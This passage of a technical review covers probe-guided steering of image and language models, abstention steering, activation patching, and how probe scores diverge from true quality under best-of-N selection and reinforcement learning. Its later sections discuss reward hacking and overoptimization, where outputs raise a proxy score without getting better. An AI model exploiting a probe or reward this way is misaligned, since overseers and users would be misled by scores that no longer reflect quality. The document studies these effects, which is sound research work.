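*RODS* (2025) targets errors such as extra or missing fingers. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it as intervening when the direction of denoising becomes unstable. In badly generated faces and animals, the deviations often began midway through sampling, later than the layout errors that Attend-and-Excite corrects. The 2026 paper also describes a method that uses an anomaly detector to adjust attention, but this method requires the image model's original training data.

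Some quality predictors use the denoiser's features and come closer to an error probe. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) trains a head on these features to predict which of two noisy images people would prefer. The predictor StitchVM joins the first blocks of a frozen denoiser to the later part of a reward model, and guidance can follow its gradient. *VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) improved on this method and raised the target reward further. These results show that gradients from internal features can move images toward a predicted preference. They don't show whether the gradients would restore a missing hand, since an average preference score may hardly change when a hand is missing. For video, *LatSearch* (2026) scores unfinished clips directly, but uses the scores to search among candidates instead of to guide sampling.

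### How the score can rise without a better image

A gradient gives the direction that raises the probe's score fastest, which need not be the change a person would make. The latent of a 512-pixel Stable Diffusion image has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers. Suppose the probe's total before the sigmoid changes by 0.01 for each unit of change in any of them. Shifting every number by 0.01 in the favourable direction raises the total by 16,384 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1.6, which raises the predicted chance of a good image from 50% to 84%. A random shift of the same size would typically change the total by only about 0.013. The guided shift is much smaller than the noise in an early latent, and it is not guaranteed to add the missing object.

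Attend-and-Excite reports this problem when smoothing is left out. For the prompt "a rabbit with a crown", attention to "crown" became very high in one small patch on the rabbit's head, which satisfied the loss, but no full crown appeared. Smoothing makes each position's value depend on its neighbours, so a single patch is no longer enough. This fix relies on the fact that objects cover an area, and there may be no equally simple rule for a general error probe.

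In *Readout Guidance*, strong guidance produced cartoonish colours and surreal scenes with little texture, although the people still had exactly the requested pose. The head measured only pose, so it did not penalise these flaws. Similarly, if an error probe is trained on ordinary failures, its training data may not include the unnatural images that its own gradient produces.

Even measures that play no part in the steering can miss damage to the images. Parihar and colleagues compared their method with a simpler edit that shifts the bottleneck activation in a fixed direction. The simpler edit scored better on both gender balance (0.001 against 0.049) and FID (37.4 against 50.3), yet its images contained visible artifacts. Wang and colleagues ran a stronger check by grading each of their images with several classifiers of different designs. Accuracy stayed between 96.5% and 97.2% on CIFAR-10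 and between 71.8% and 75.8% on ImageNet, so the steering wasn't exploiting a flaw in one classifier.

### Step size, timing and noise

Small steps keep the activations closer to those the probe was trained on. In Readout Guidance, dividing the gradient by its magnitude gave the best images, because a sudden large gradient could no longer cause a large jump. Without this, some images had too much contrast and colour. Lowering the guidance strength or trying another seed also helped. Parihar and colleagues found that stronger guidance improved balance but worsened FID, so a developer has to choose the strength using a measure of image quality separate from the probe.

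Stopping guidance early gives the model time to repair the picture. Readout Guidance applies the pose gradient only in the first half of sampling, because later guidance competes with realistic detail. This suits layout errors, but it isn't a general rule. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, steering only in the second half reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 24.2% for the first half. Their direction came from lightly noised images and didn't match the activations at high noise. Guidance therefore has to act while the model can still change the target property, and at noise levels where the probe or direction is valid.

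The choice of block also affects accuracy. In the same study, steering an encoder block reached 97.9% accuracy, while steering the bottleneck reached 47.4%, perhaps because the skip connections carried unedited features around the bottleneck.

Training the head on noisy images, with the step number as an input, makes it usable for more of the sampling process. When Readout Guidance removed the step number, the images matched the requested pose but soon stopped looking natural. Training on noisy images may not be enough for an error probe in the earliest steps, though. Wang and colleagues trained probes to predict an image's class from activations at high noise. The probes did little better than chance on finished images with fresh noise added, but did better on activations recorded during generation. Heavy fresh noise can make the model produce a different picture that the original label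 doesn't fit. A probe for early errors should therefore be trained on activations recorded during generation, each labeled with the outcome of the same run.

High noise also makes the gradient less reliable, because an early forecast averages over many possible images. If the dog could end up on the left or the right, the forecast may show two faint half-dogs, and a probe could report an error even though either outcome would be fine. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Kim found that one guided step raised a preference score less than half as much at high noise as at low noise, whether the guidance used gradients through the forecast or StitchVM. Kim's method looks one step ahead to 60% of the current noise level, computes the gradient there and translates it back to the current latent. This worked better than either alternative, but the translation requires another backward pass through the denoiser,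 unless a small extra network learns to approximate it.

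## Steering a language model's hidden states away from error

A linear probe can guide edits to a language model's hidden states without backpropagation, because the gradient of its score points in the same direction w for every activation h. Moving h against w always lowers the error the probe predicts, but correcting the model's answer has proved much harder.

### Adding a direction or removing one

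Additive steering adds the same direction v to every activation, with strength c:

h′ = h + c·v

To steer a model away from error, a developer can set the steering vector v to −w, where w is the error probe's weight vector, or to the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones.

Projection removes the part of h that lies along a direction. If ŵ = w/‖w‖ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, that part has size h·ŵ, and the edit is:

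h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

After projection, h′·ŵ is 0 for every activation, so the probe gives them all the same score. Projection and additive steering both change activations that already had a low predicted error. Additive steering pushes these activations further than necessary, and projection can raise their scores.

### The smallest edit that satisfies the probe

A more careful system would change only the activations that score too high, and as little as possible. Suppose that it has to bring w·h down to a threshold t. It needs the shortest v for which w·(h + v) ≤ t. Any part of v at right angles to w adds length without changing the score, so the shortest v must be a multiple of w. Writing it as k·w and setting the new score equal to t gives:

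w·h + k‖w‖² = t, so k = (t − w·h)/‖w‖²

The edit is therefore:

v = ((t − w·h)/‖w‖²)·w if w·h is above t, and v = 0 otherwise

For example, let w = (3, 4), h = (2, 1) and t = 5. The score is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10, and ‖w‖² is 25, so k = (5 − 10)/25 = −0.2. The edit is (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. The new activation is (1.4, 0.2), and its score is 4.2 + 0.8 = 5. Reaching the same score by changing only one number would require lowering the first by 1.67 or the second by 1.25.

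A logistic probe's predicted chance of error stays at or below α when w·h is at most t = ln(α/(1 − α)) − b. For a limit of 30%, w·h + b must be at most −0.85.

### Steering only where it helps

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, built a method called MERA around this edit. They trained a linear probe for each layer to predict the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label. The system then applies the smallest edit at every layer and token. (One formula in the paper takes the larger of 0 and k, which must be a slip, because k is negative whenever the score is too high.)

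The threshold comes from a separate set of calibration examples. Hedström and colleagues tried ten thresholds and accepted one only if it raised accuracy by more than this margin:

√(ln(2K/δ)/(2N))

K is the number of thresholds, N is the number of examples, and δ is the accepted chance of a mistake, set to 1%. If no threshold passes, the system does not steer the model. With ten thresholds, the margin is 12.3 percentage points for 250 examples and 6.2 points for 1,000, so the rule rejects many small but real gains.

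Even so, the margin is too narrow for the guarantee the paper claims. The formula assumes that each example contributes a value between 0 and 1. But steering can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the change per example ranges from −1 to 1, and the margin should be about twice as wide.

The tests covered six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on five tasks. Each model's answers were read in two ways, giving 12 results per task. The score is the share of errors removed if accuracy rises, or the share of correct answers lost, as a negative number, if it falls. For example, an increase in accuracy from 80% to 90% removes half the errors and scores 0.5.

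| Task | Improved | Unchanged | Worse | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Spam detection | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.70 |
| High-school exam questions | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Professional exam questions | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Both losses were small, at −0.01, but adding the weights of a logistic probe at a fixed strength gave scores ranging from 0.88 down to −1.00, the score when every answer is wrong. Calibration therefore makes steering safer.

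The gains are mostly on tasks with two or three possible labels. A small model may fail such a task because it overuses one label, and a shift in one direction could fix that without improving its judgement. In one result that fits this explanation, MERA scored 0.87 with the smallest Llama model on the spam task, but appending "Think before you answer." to the prompt already gave 0.79. Steering seldom helped on exam questions, which each need different knowledge.

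*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) tested MERA on reducing toxic text and found that it improved an existing steering method in every case. For the same reduction in toxicity, however, the model usually lost more general knowledge with MERA than with the paper's own method. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) points out that MERA was designed mainly for tasks with labelled answers and doesn't directly address open-ended text.

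### Why the best probe can steer badly

The smallest edit to a hidden state that produces a given change in the probe's score may change the model's output less than an edit in a different direction would.

Suppose the first number in an activation is an error signal plus background variation, and the second is the background alone. The error signal is 1 in failures and 0 in successes, and the background averages 0 in both. The mean difference between failures and successes is (1, 0). The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the background and leaves only the error signal.

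A failure with no background has h = (1, 0). The smallest edit that brings the probe's score to 0 is (−0.5, 0.5), which gives (0.5, 0.5). The probe gives this state the same score as a success with a background of 0.5. But if later layers use only the first number, the edit has removed only half of the error signal, while a shift of the same length along the mean difference would have removed 71%.

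In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole family of directions between these two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how activations vary together within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and w_λ points almost along the mean difference. As λ shrinks, w_λ turns further away from background variation, and if Σ is invertible it approaches the classical Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in units of τ, the average variance within a class. If the background in the example has variance 1, w_λ points along (2, −1) at λ = τ, partway between the two extremes.

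The researchers used one layer each of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). Pushing harder along any direction strengthens its effect, so they compared the directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences.

For both truthfulness and the sentiment of reviews, the best probes were near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference was a much weaker probe, at 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the measure of steering was how far it raised the true answer's log-probability relative to the best false answer's:

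| Model | Effect at λ = τ, as a share of the mean difference's effect | Same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 21% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 | 64% | 130% |

Geometry explains much of the shortfall. The best probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and at a fixed side effect, steering along the probe directions could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as steering along the mean difference.

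The column for matched texts comes from a control that removed an instruction from the steering prompts because the probe's texts lacked it. Gemma's figure of 130% mainly reflects a drop in the mean difference's effect, from 0.56 to 0.19, without the instruction. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference in the main test. An intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better, but this gain shrank or disappeared with matched texts. The best steering direction therefore depends on the concept, the model and the prompt.

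Hedström and colleagues' results are also evidence against a general rule that the mean difference steers better than the probe direction. With the same calibration, the probe direction improved 24 of their 60 results and the mean difference improved 15. But the comparison isn't conclusive either, because they didn't hold side effects constant and they built the mean difference from only the 100 training examples with the highest error and the 100 with the lowest.

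### Turning wrong answers into abstentions

Steering can also aim for an honest "I don't know", which doesn't require the model to find the right answer. Sadeghi and Becker gave their three models 4,000 factual questions and collected one ordinary answer and five random samples for each question. When none of the six answers was right, they counted the ordinary answer as uncertain if at most two of the five samples repeated it, and as confident if at least four did.

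The steering direction was the average activation for questions with no right answer among the six, minus the average for questions with at least one. The table gives the rise in abstentions, in percentage points:

| Model | Uncertain errors | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 44 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 30 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 | 18 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

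In Gemma, this meant withholding about 70 wrong answers and losing 5 right ones. But the two groups of errors contained 904 questions, so the model still gave most of its wrong answers, and the most confident ones were the least affected.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests why uncertain answers change more easily. In Gemma 3 27B, steering changed abstention mainly by shifting confidence between the real answers and the option to abstain. It hardly changed how much confidence the model needed before answering. If the model were only slightly more confident in an answer than in abstaining, a little steering would therefore be enough to make it abstain.

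The direction may also represent abstention more than error. The models already declined most questions, and these abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the examples with no right answer. The mean difference therefore mostly separates questions the model will decline from questions it can answer. Sadeghi and Becker did not test a direction based on wrong answers alone.

Steering rarely corrected an answer. Across the three models, 139 questions were answered wrongly even though at least one of the five samples was right. Steering corrected roughly 10 of these answers, and a random direction corrected about 9. In those cases, the right and wrong answers were probably almost equally likely, so a push in any direction could have changed the result.

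### Steering only flagged questions

A gate can limit steering to questions with a high predicted error. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that such a gate should keep at least 80% of the extra abstentions on uncertain errors and lose at most half as many right answers as steering without it. With their probe, the gate met both conditions only in Qwen, where it kept 84% of the extra abstentions and reduced the loss of right answers from 3 points to 0.8. In Llama it kept 65% of the extra abstentions. In Gemma it kept 95%, but there was little loss to prevent.

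A gate based on the entropy of the model's first answer token passed only in Llama, so the probe was not clearly better than output confidence. Both gates used the full steering strength. A fairer baseline is to steer every question more weakly, so that the model loses the same number of right answers. The probe gate produced more abstentions on uncertain errors than this baseline in all three models: 29 points against 25 in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen, and 17 against 15 in Gemma.

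Other studies confirm that steering can greatly change how often a model abstains, and that this can hurt its performance on answerable questions. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), steering raised the number of abstentions from 132 to 316 on 400 questions about things such as songs and films. In one test in *Dr. No* (2026), which steers models that take images as well as text, steering raised the score on unanswerable questions from 68.0 to 91.3 but lowered the score on answerable ones from 75.8 to 44.0. A developer who only wants to withhold doubtful answers should compare steering with a simple threshold on the probe's score, which leaves every other answer unchanged.

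### Steering a solution to a maths problem

Yuan and colleagues tried to correct the reasoning itself, using their probe's direction to edit the activations during generation:

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

The effect of the strength α follows from taking the component of both sides along ŵ. Since ŵ·ŵ = 1:

h′·ŵ = h·ŵ − α(h·ŵ) = (1 − α)(h·ŵ)

At α = 1, this is the projection described earlier. At α = 8, it leaves −7 times the original component. The table gives that factor and the share of problems solved:

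| Strength α | Factor on the original component | Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 1 | 53% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 56% | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 55% | 61% |
| 2 | −1 | 55% | 62% |
| 5 | −4 | 56% | 60% |
| 8 | −7 | 47% | 64% |

Most of these changes could be noise. Even with 200 problems, as in the detection test, an accuracy of 55% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

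The formula also doesn't always steer away from error. At a strength of α = 8, it changes an h·ŵ of 2 to −14, which lowers the predicted error, but it also changes an h·ŵ of −2 to 14, which raises it. Any α above 1 moves activations from the favourable side of zero to the error side, and a larger α moves them further.

A further problem with the zero point is that Yuan and colleagues fitted the probe to standardised activations, subtracting the average and dividing by the spread in each dimension, but the steering formula does neither. Unless their software converted the direction to account for this, the sign of h·ŵ may be a poor guide to whether the probe predicts an error. The smallest edit avoids both problems because it uses the probe's actual score and doesn't change low-scoring activations.

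### Patching in activations from a correct solution

Yuan and colleagues also took activations from a correct solution and inserted them into a new attempt at the same problem, a technique called activation patching. They either replaced the activation completely or blended the two:

h′ = (1 − α)·h_wrong + α·h_correct

They used only problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed:

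| Edit | Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with the correct solution's activation | 35% | 33% |
| Blend, α = 0.3 | 52% | 20% |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

The paper describes all these interventions as failures, but subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 15 problems for that model, in which case the gain would be two problems. The test is too small to show whether steering works.

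Replacing or blending whole activations clearly did damage, but this can't isolate the effect of the error signal, because an activation contains much more than that signal, including information about the words written so far. Two solutions to the same problem contain different words, so an activation from one may not fit the text of the other. A half-and-half blend did worse than complete replacement, perhaps because it matched neither text.

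### Diagnostic or causal?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is diagnostic and not causal. None of their methods reliably improved the reasoning, which supports their view that the signal can't be used to correct errors. Showing that the signal isn't causal would require evidence that changing it, with everything else held constant, has no effect on the answer.

Two of the four experiments, choosing among finished solutions and asking the model to revise its work, never change the signal, so they can't show what changing it would do. Patching changes far too much at once to isolate the direction's effect. Only steering tests the direction on its own, but that experiment used a flawed formula and was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

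A larger study gives better evidence that fixed edits don't correct reasoning, but it also casts doubt on the thermometer comparison. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions. The study targeted what Liu calls overthinking, which means long wrong answers to questions that the model got right in at least 60% of its samples.

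A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only 4.9 points better than always guessing the more common type. A probe that distinguished overthinking from correct answers reached 81.5%. Liu then tested 29 combinations of direction, layer and strength, and none reliably improved accuracy. On all 1,273 test questions, steering with a direction chosen for each type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 2.4. Steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the runs Liu examined in detail, so the edits were strong enough to affect the output. The same code also steered the model toward refusing requests.

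When Liu projected out the overthinking direction, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, with 131 wrong answers becoming right and 177 right answers becoming wrong. Removing ten random directions, one at a time, raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points. Removing the overthinking direction should have had no effect if it were only a readout, so it seems to affect the answer, though not in a way that lets a fixed edit improve accuracy.

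One explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with computation the model needs. About 88% of it was shared with a general direction separating right answers from wrong ones, and steering along that shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Liu also couldn't rule out that correct reasoning depends on the overthinking direction itself.

Liu also trained a small neural network to change each activation according to its content, and this more flexible edit did slightly better. It corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy by 2.8 points. This is one positive result among many tests, so it needs replication, but it suggests that steering may work even where a single fixed direction fails. For comparison, taking a majority vote among ten samples raised accuracy by 7.4 points but took ten times as much computation to generate.

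Steering can also fail for goals other than reducing errors. *Steering off Course* (2025) found that many language models showed no improvement from common steering methods, and that some got worse.

### Repairing errors in recall from the prompt

Some errors do respond to a probe. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that assign a word to each of two keys, such as "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with filler text after each. The model then has to give the word for KEY1, which is harder because the filler repeats the competing word.

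With 256 filler tokens, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 answered 20% of these prompts correctly. When it gave one of the other candidate words, a linear probe on the last layer identified the right word 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. But the probe's accuracy fell to 39% with 512 filler tokens, and it was 12% to 35% in a version where the model had to recall the first of several values for the same key.

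Patching also worked better in this setting. Karim and colleagues paired each failing prompt with one that had the same keys and values in the same positions but easier filler. Inserting the easier prompt's activations from the attention part of one late layer of Gemma 2 recovered 36% of the right answer's lost advantage over its competitor. Doing the same with the feed-forward part of that layer, which processes each token separately, reduced the advantage. These matched prompts avoid the main weakness of transplanting activations between two different maths solutions.

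With 1,024 filler tokens, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that the model can still use the information, but it doesn't show that a probe can repair the error, because whoever adds the reminder has to know which assignment matters.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested such a repair on a similar task. The prompt lists several entities with a one-word task for each, adds distracting text and asks for the task of one entity. A probe predicts the right word from the activation at the end of the prompt. The system intervenes only when the model's own answer differs from the probe's. It then adds a vector that points from the model's word toward the probe's word and is half as long as the activation. It never uses the correct label.

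They applied this to saved versions of two Pythia models from different points in training. For comparison, they also steered toward the known right word and in a random direction. The table gives the number of wrong answers that each edit repaired:

| Model and training step | Wrong answers | Steered toward the right word | Steered toward the probe's word | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
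| Pythia 1.4 billion, step 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia 1.4 billion, step 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia 6.9 billion, step 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia 6.9 billion, step 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

At the end of training, the probe-guided edit raised accuracy over all prompts from 32.3% to 75.3% in the smaller model and from 32.1% to 59.7% in the larger one, counting any right answers it turned wrong. At step 8,000, it slightly lowered accuracy in both models, even though steering toward the right word already fixed most of the smaller model's errors. The edit therefore helps little unless the probe can pick the right target.

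If the possible answers are known, a simpler repair for this task may be to return the word the probe identifies. In a second implementation, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe identified the right word in 95% of the fully trained smaller model's failures. Steering would be more useful when the model has to continue writing after the recalled word.

Being able to decode the right answer from a model's activations also doesn't prove that its last layer loses information. Suppose that the right answer is either A or B, and that the model always scores A at 0 but scores B at −1 when B is right and −2 when it isn't. The model always answers A, but the right answer can always be read from B's score. In a small test on the errors of the fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model, a decoder using the output scores identified the right word 18% of the time and one using the final activation 14%, so the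 test gave no sign that the activation contained more information than the scores.

### What separates recall errors from failed reasoning

The probe in the recall task predicts the correct word, which gives the system a specific target for each prompt, while an error probe predicts only that something is wrong. Subtracting the same error direction from every solution can't supply a proof's missing step, because the edit contains no information about that step. The edit can make a model more likely to abstain, reduce its preference for one label, or change its choice between nearly tied answers. Most of the successful edits described above could work in one of those ways.

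The recall task only requires the model to select the right word from the prompt at a single token, whereas a mistake in a long solution can affect hundreds of later tokens, and steering doesn't erase the text that already contains it. Liu's probe for overthinking reached only 54.4% balanced accuracy at the end of the prompt, compared with 50% for guessing, so most of its signal appeared while the model was reasoning. Such a probe may become accurate only when little of the output remains to be steered.

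Values that a model has to compute fall between these cases. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to decode a variable's final value in executed Python programs with a probe. For four code models, the probe did about as well as guessing among the values in the prompt. Steering toward the decoded value repaired 49% of one model's errors, but steering toward a wrong value repaired 33%. Without that control, most of the repairs would have seemed to show that the model had computed the right value but did not output it.

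## What happens to the probe when outputs are optimized against it

Steering can lower a probe's error score without correcting the answer. Score and quality can also diverge whenever a system favours outputs that score well, even if it never edits an activation. The score is a proxy for quality, and according to Goodhart's law a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The loss of reliability depends on how strongly the system optimizes for the score. A single threshold applies little pressure, choosing the best of many candidates applies more, and following gradients or training the model on the score applies the most.

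### Selecting by score

Let S be the probe's score for an output, reversed so that higher is better, and let Q be the output's true quality. Both are in standard deviations from the average for the same prompt. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then:

Q = ρS + √(1 − ρ²)·E

E is a standard normal error independent of S, so it still averages zero among outputs selected on S. Their expected quality is therefore ρ times their expected score.

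A threshold that keeps the better-scoring half of the outputs raises the average score by 0.80 standard deviations, and so raises average quality by 0.80ρ. Best-of-N is more selective. With ten candidates, the highest standard normal score averages 1.54, so the pick's expected quality is 1.54ρ. That is about 1.15 standard deviations above average for a probe with ρ = 0.75, but only 0.31 for one with ρ = 0.2. With 100 candidates, these figures rise to 1.88 and 0.50.

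In both cases the score rises more than the quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. If the errors are normally distributed, the curse is mild, because quality still rises with every extra candidate. If a probe's predicted error rates are accurate among outputs for the same prompt, they already account for the curse.

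### How far selection moves the output

Researchers measure the optimization pressure as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary ones. This divergence is the average of log(P/P₀) over the selected outputs, where P is an output's probability after selection and P₀ is its probability before.

For best-of-N, replace each score by its percentile u, from 0 to 1. Ordinary outputs have a uniform u, with density 1, and the highest of N has density N·u^(N−1). The average of log(N·u^(N−1)) over the picks is log N + (N − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/N. The divergence is therefore:

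log N − (N − 1)/N

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had used as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has just two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large N is. The formula is close to the true divergence when the model rarely produces the same output twice.

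Best-of-N also selects only from outputs that the model produces by itself. If one output in 1,000 wrongly gets a good score from the probe, best-of-10 returns such an output at most 1% of the time, while best-of-1,000 could do so 63% of the time. Optimizing with gradients can produce images or activations that the model would almost never produce by itself, such as the surreal scenes that result from excessive guidance.

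### When more candidates make the result worse

Real errors may not be normally distributed. If they are heavy-tailed, extreme errors are still rare but much more common than in a bell curve, so an extreme score is more likely to come from an extreme error than from high quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed a proxy that equals true quality plus an independent error. If the error has much heavier tails than the quality, the average quality of outputs that reach the required score falls back to that of ordinary outputs as the required score rises. If the error's tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps growing.

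A simple example shows the turning point. Take the probe with ρ = 0.75, but suppose that one output in 1,000 is a glitch that gets a higher score than any normal output and is only of average quality. Best-of-N avoids a glitch only if all N candidates are normal, which has probability 0.999^N:

| N | Upper bound on divergence | Expected quality without glitches | Expected quality with glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
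| 10 | 1.40 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.88 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.89 | 0.00 |

If the glitches were worse than average, quality would fall below that of a single unselected output. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the problem in training, but squeezing a probe's score into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't help best-of-N, because the same candidate still has the highest score.

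Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, networks trained to predict people's preferences, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring, but a real model's errors are probably not independent of quality, and a developer would have to check an error probe's tails separately.

### Evidence from reward models

Reward models supplied the first careful measurements of this effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, used these to select answers with N as high as 60,000, and scored the winners with the large model. The true score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, it followed:

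R = d(α − βd)

The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets the damage from overoptimization. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. It rose and fell similarly under reinforcement learning. Larger proxies and more training data improved the results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because the true score would keep rising with them.

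*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the allowed divergence. If data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. A developer who increases N without improving the probe should therefore expect little extra gain.

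Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that true quality can change direction at most once as N grows. The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the correct outputs are those between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the probe's score, plus the top 0.1%. Best-of-N accuracy is then 20% with one sample, 30% with three, 3% with 30 and 63% with 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if true quality changes direction at most once as the probe's score rises.

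Probes have done well under moderate selection. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to choose among attempts by Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, to fix false claims in its own answers. The success rate kept rising up to N = 256 attempts, a divergence of at most 4.5, and ended nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma rated the attempts itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, judged the results, so the gain isn't just a rise in the probes' own scores.

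### Filtering a frozen model

Filtering and selection don't change the model's weights, so the model cannot adapt to the probe. On the same kind of prompts, the next unfiltered output is as likely to contain an error the probe misses as the last one was.

The probe can still appear to get worse even though it hasn't changed. In the earlier example of withholding answers, a probe flagged 320 of 400 wrong answers and let through the other 80, which scored below the threshold. A developer who tests the probe only on delivered answers will therefore find that it catches none of the errors. The developer should instead test it on a sample taken before the filter.

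People can also optimize against the probe when the model itself is frozen. A team that tries 50 prompt templates and keeps the one with the best average probe score is running best-of-50 on templates, and part of the winning score may come from the probe's errors.

### Probes as training rewards

Optimization pressure builds up during training, because each update favours outputs that scored well and the next outputs come from the updated model. Cui and colleagues used their Diffusion Probe fairly indirectly, alongside Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for image models that generates several images for each prompt and learns from their relative scores. The probe sorted the images early in denoising so that the system could avoid finishing unpromising ones. Training batches contained 2.5 times as many high-quality samples, and the share of usable training data rose by 40%. PickScore,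 the image-quality measure they tracked during training, rose faster and more smoothly.

Cui and colleagues don't report whether the probe was still accurate on the trained model's attention maps. They also describe the PickScore curve as the reward curve, so it shows faster optimization but isn't an independent test of the images.

Prasad and colleagues used probe scores in the reward itself. Gemma wrote long factual answers, and one pair of probes located the factual claims and flagged those that were probably false. Gemma then had to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and two other probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward combined this score with the original model's judgement of whether the text was readable and on topic. Gemini had labelled the data for all four probes.

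During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text written by the model being trained. The model being trained could therefore earn a higher reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. Prasad and colleagues also never trained the model on the scores of the probes that flag false claims.

With the corrections inserted as the model wrote, and the best of 32 attempts at each, the system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model:

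- The trained model made fewer false claims even without corrections, which accounts for 10 percentage points.
- Inserted corrections made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounts for 35 points.
- The corrections themselves resolved false claims, which accounts for 13 points.

The original model, with the same monitor and inserted corrections but no training, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so about half of the benefit was available without training on the probes. Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search.

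After training, Prasad and colleagues found that the reward probes chose corrections about equally well from the trained model's activations and from the frozen copy's, though they tested only one training run. On the trained model's activations, 85% of the claims that the monitor flagged were false, and it caught 56% of all false claims. Before training, the probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on claims that Gemini had located. The results from before and after training use different measures and conditions, so they don't show whether detection got worse.

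Other checks tested whether the trained model had lowered its hallucination rate through shortcuts. It made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it didn't improve by saying less. Gemini preferred its answers in 50.9% of pairs. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, except for a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

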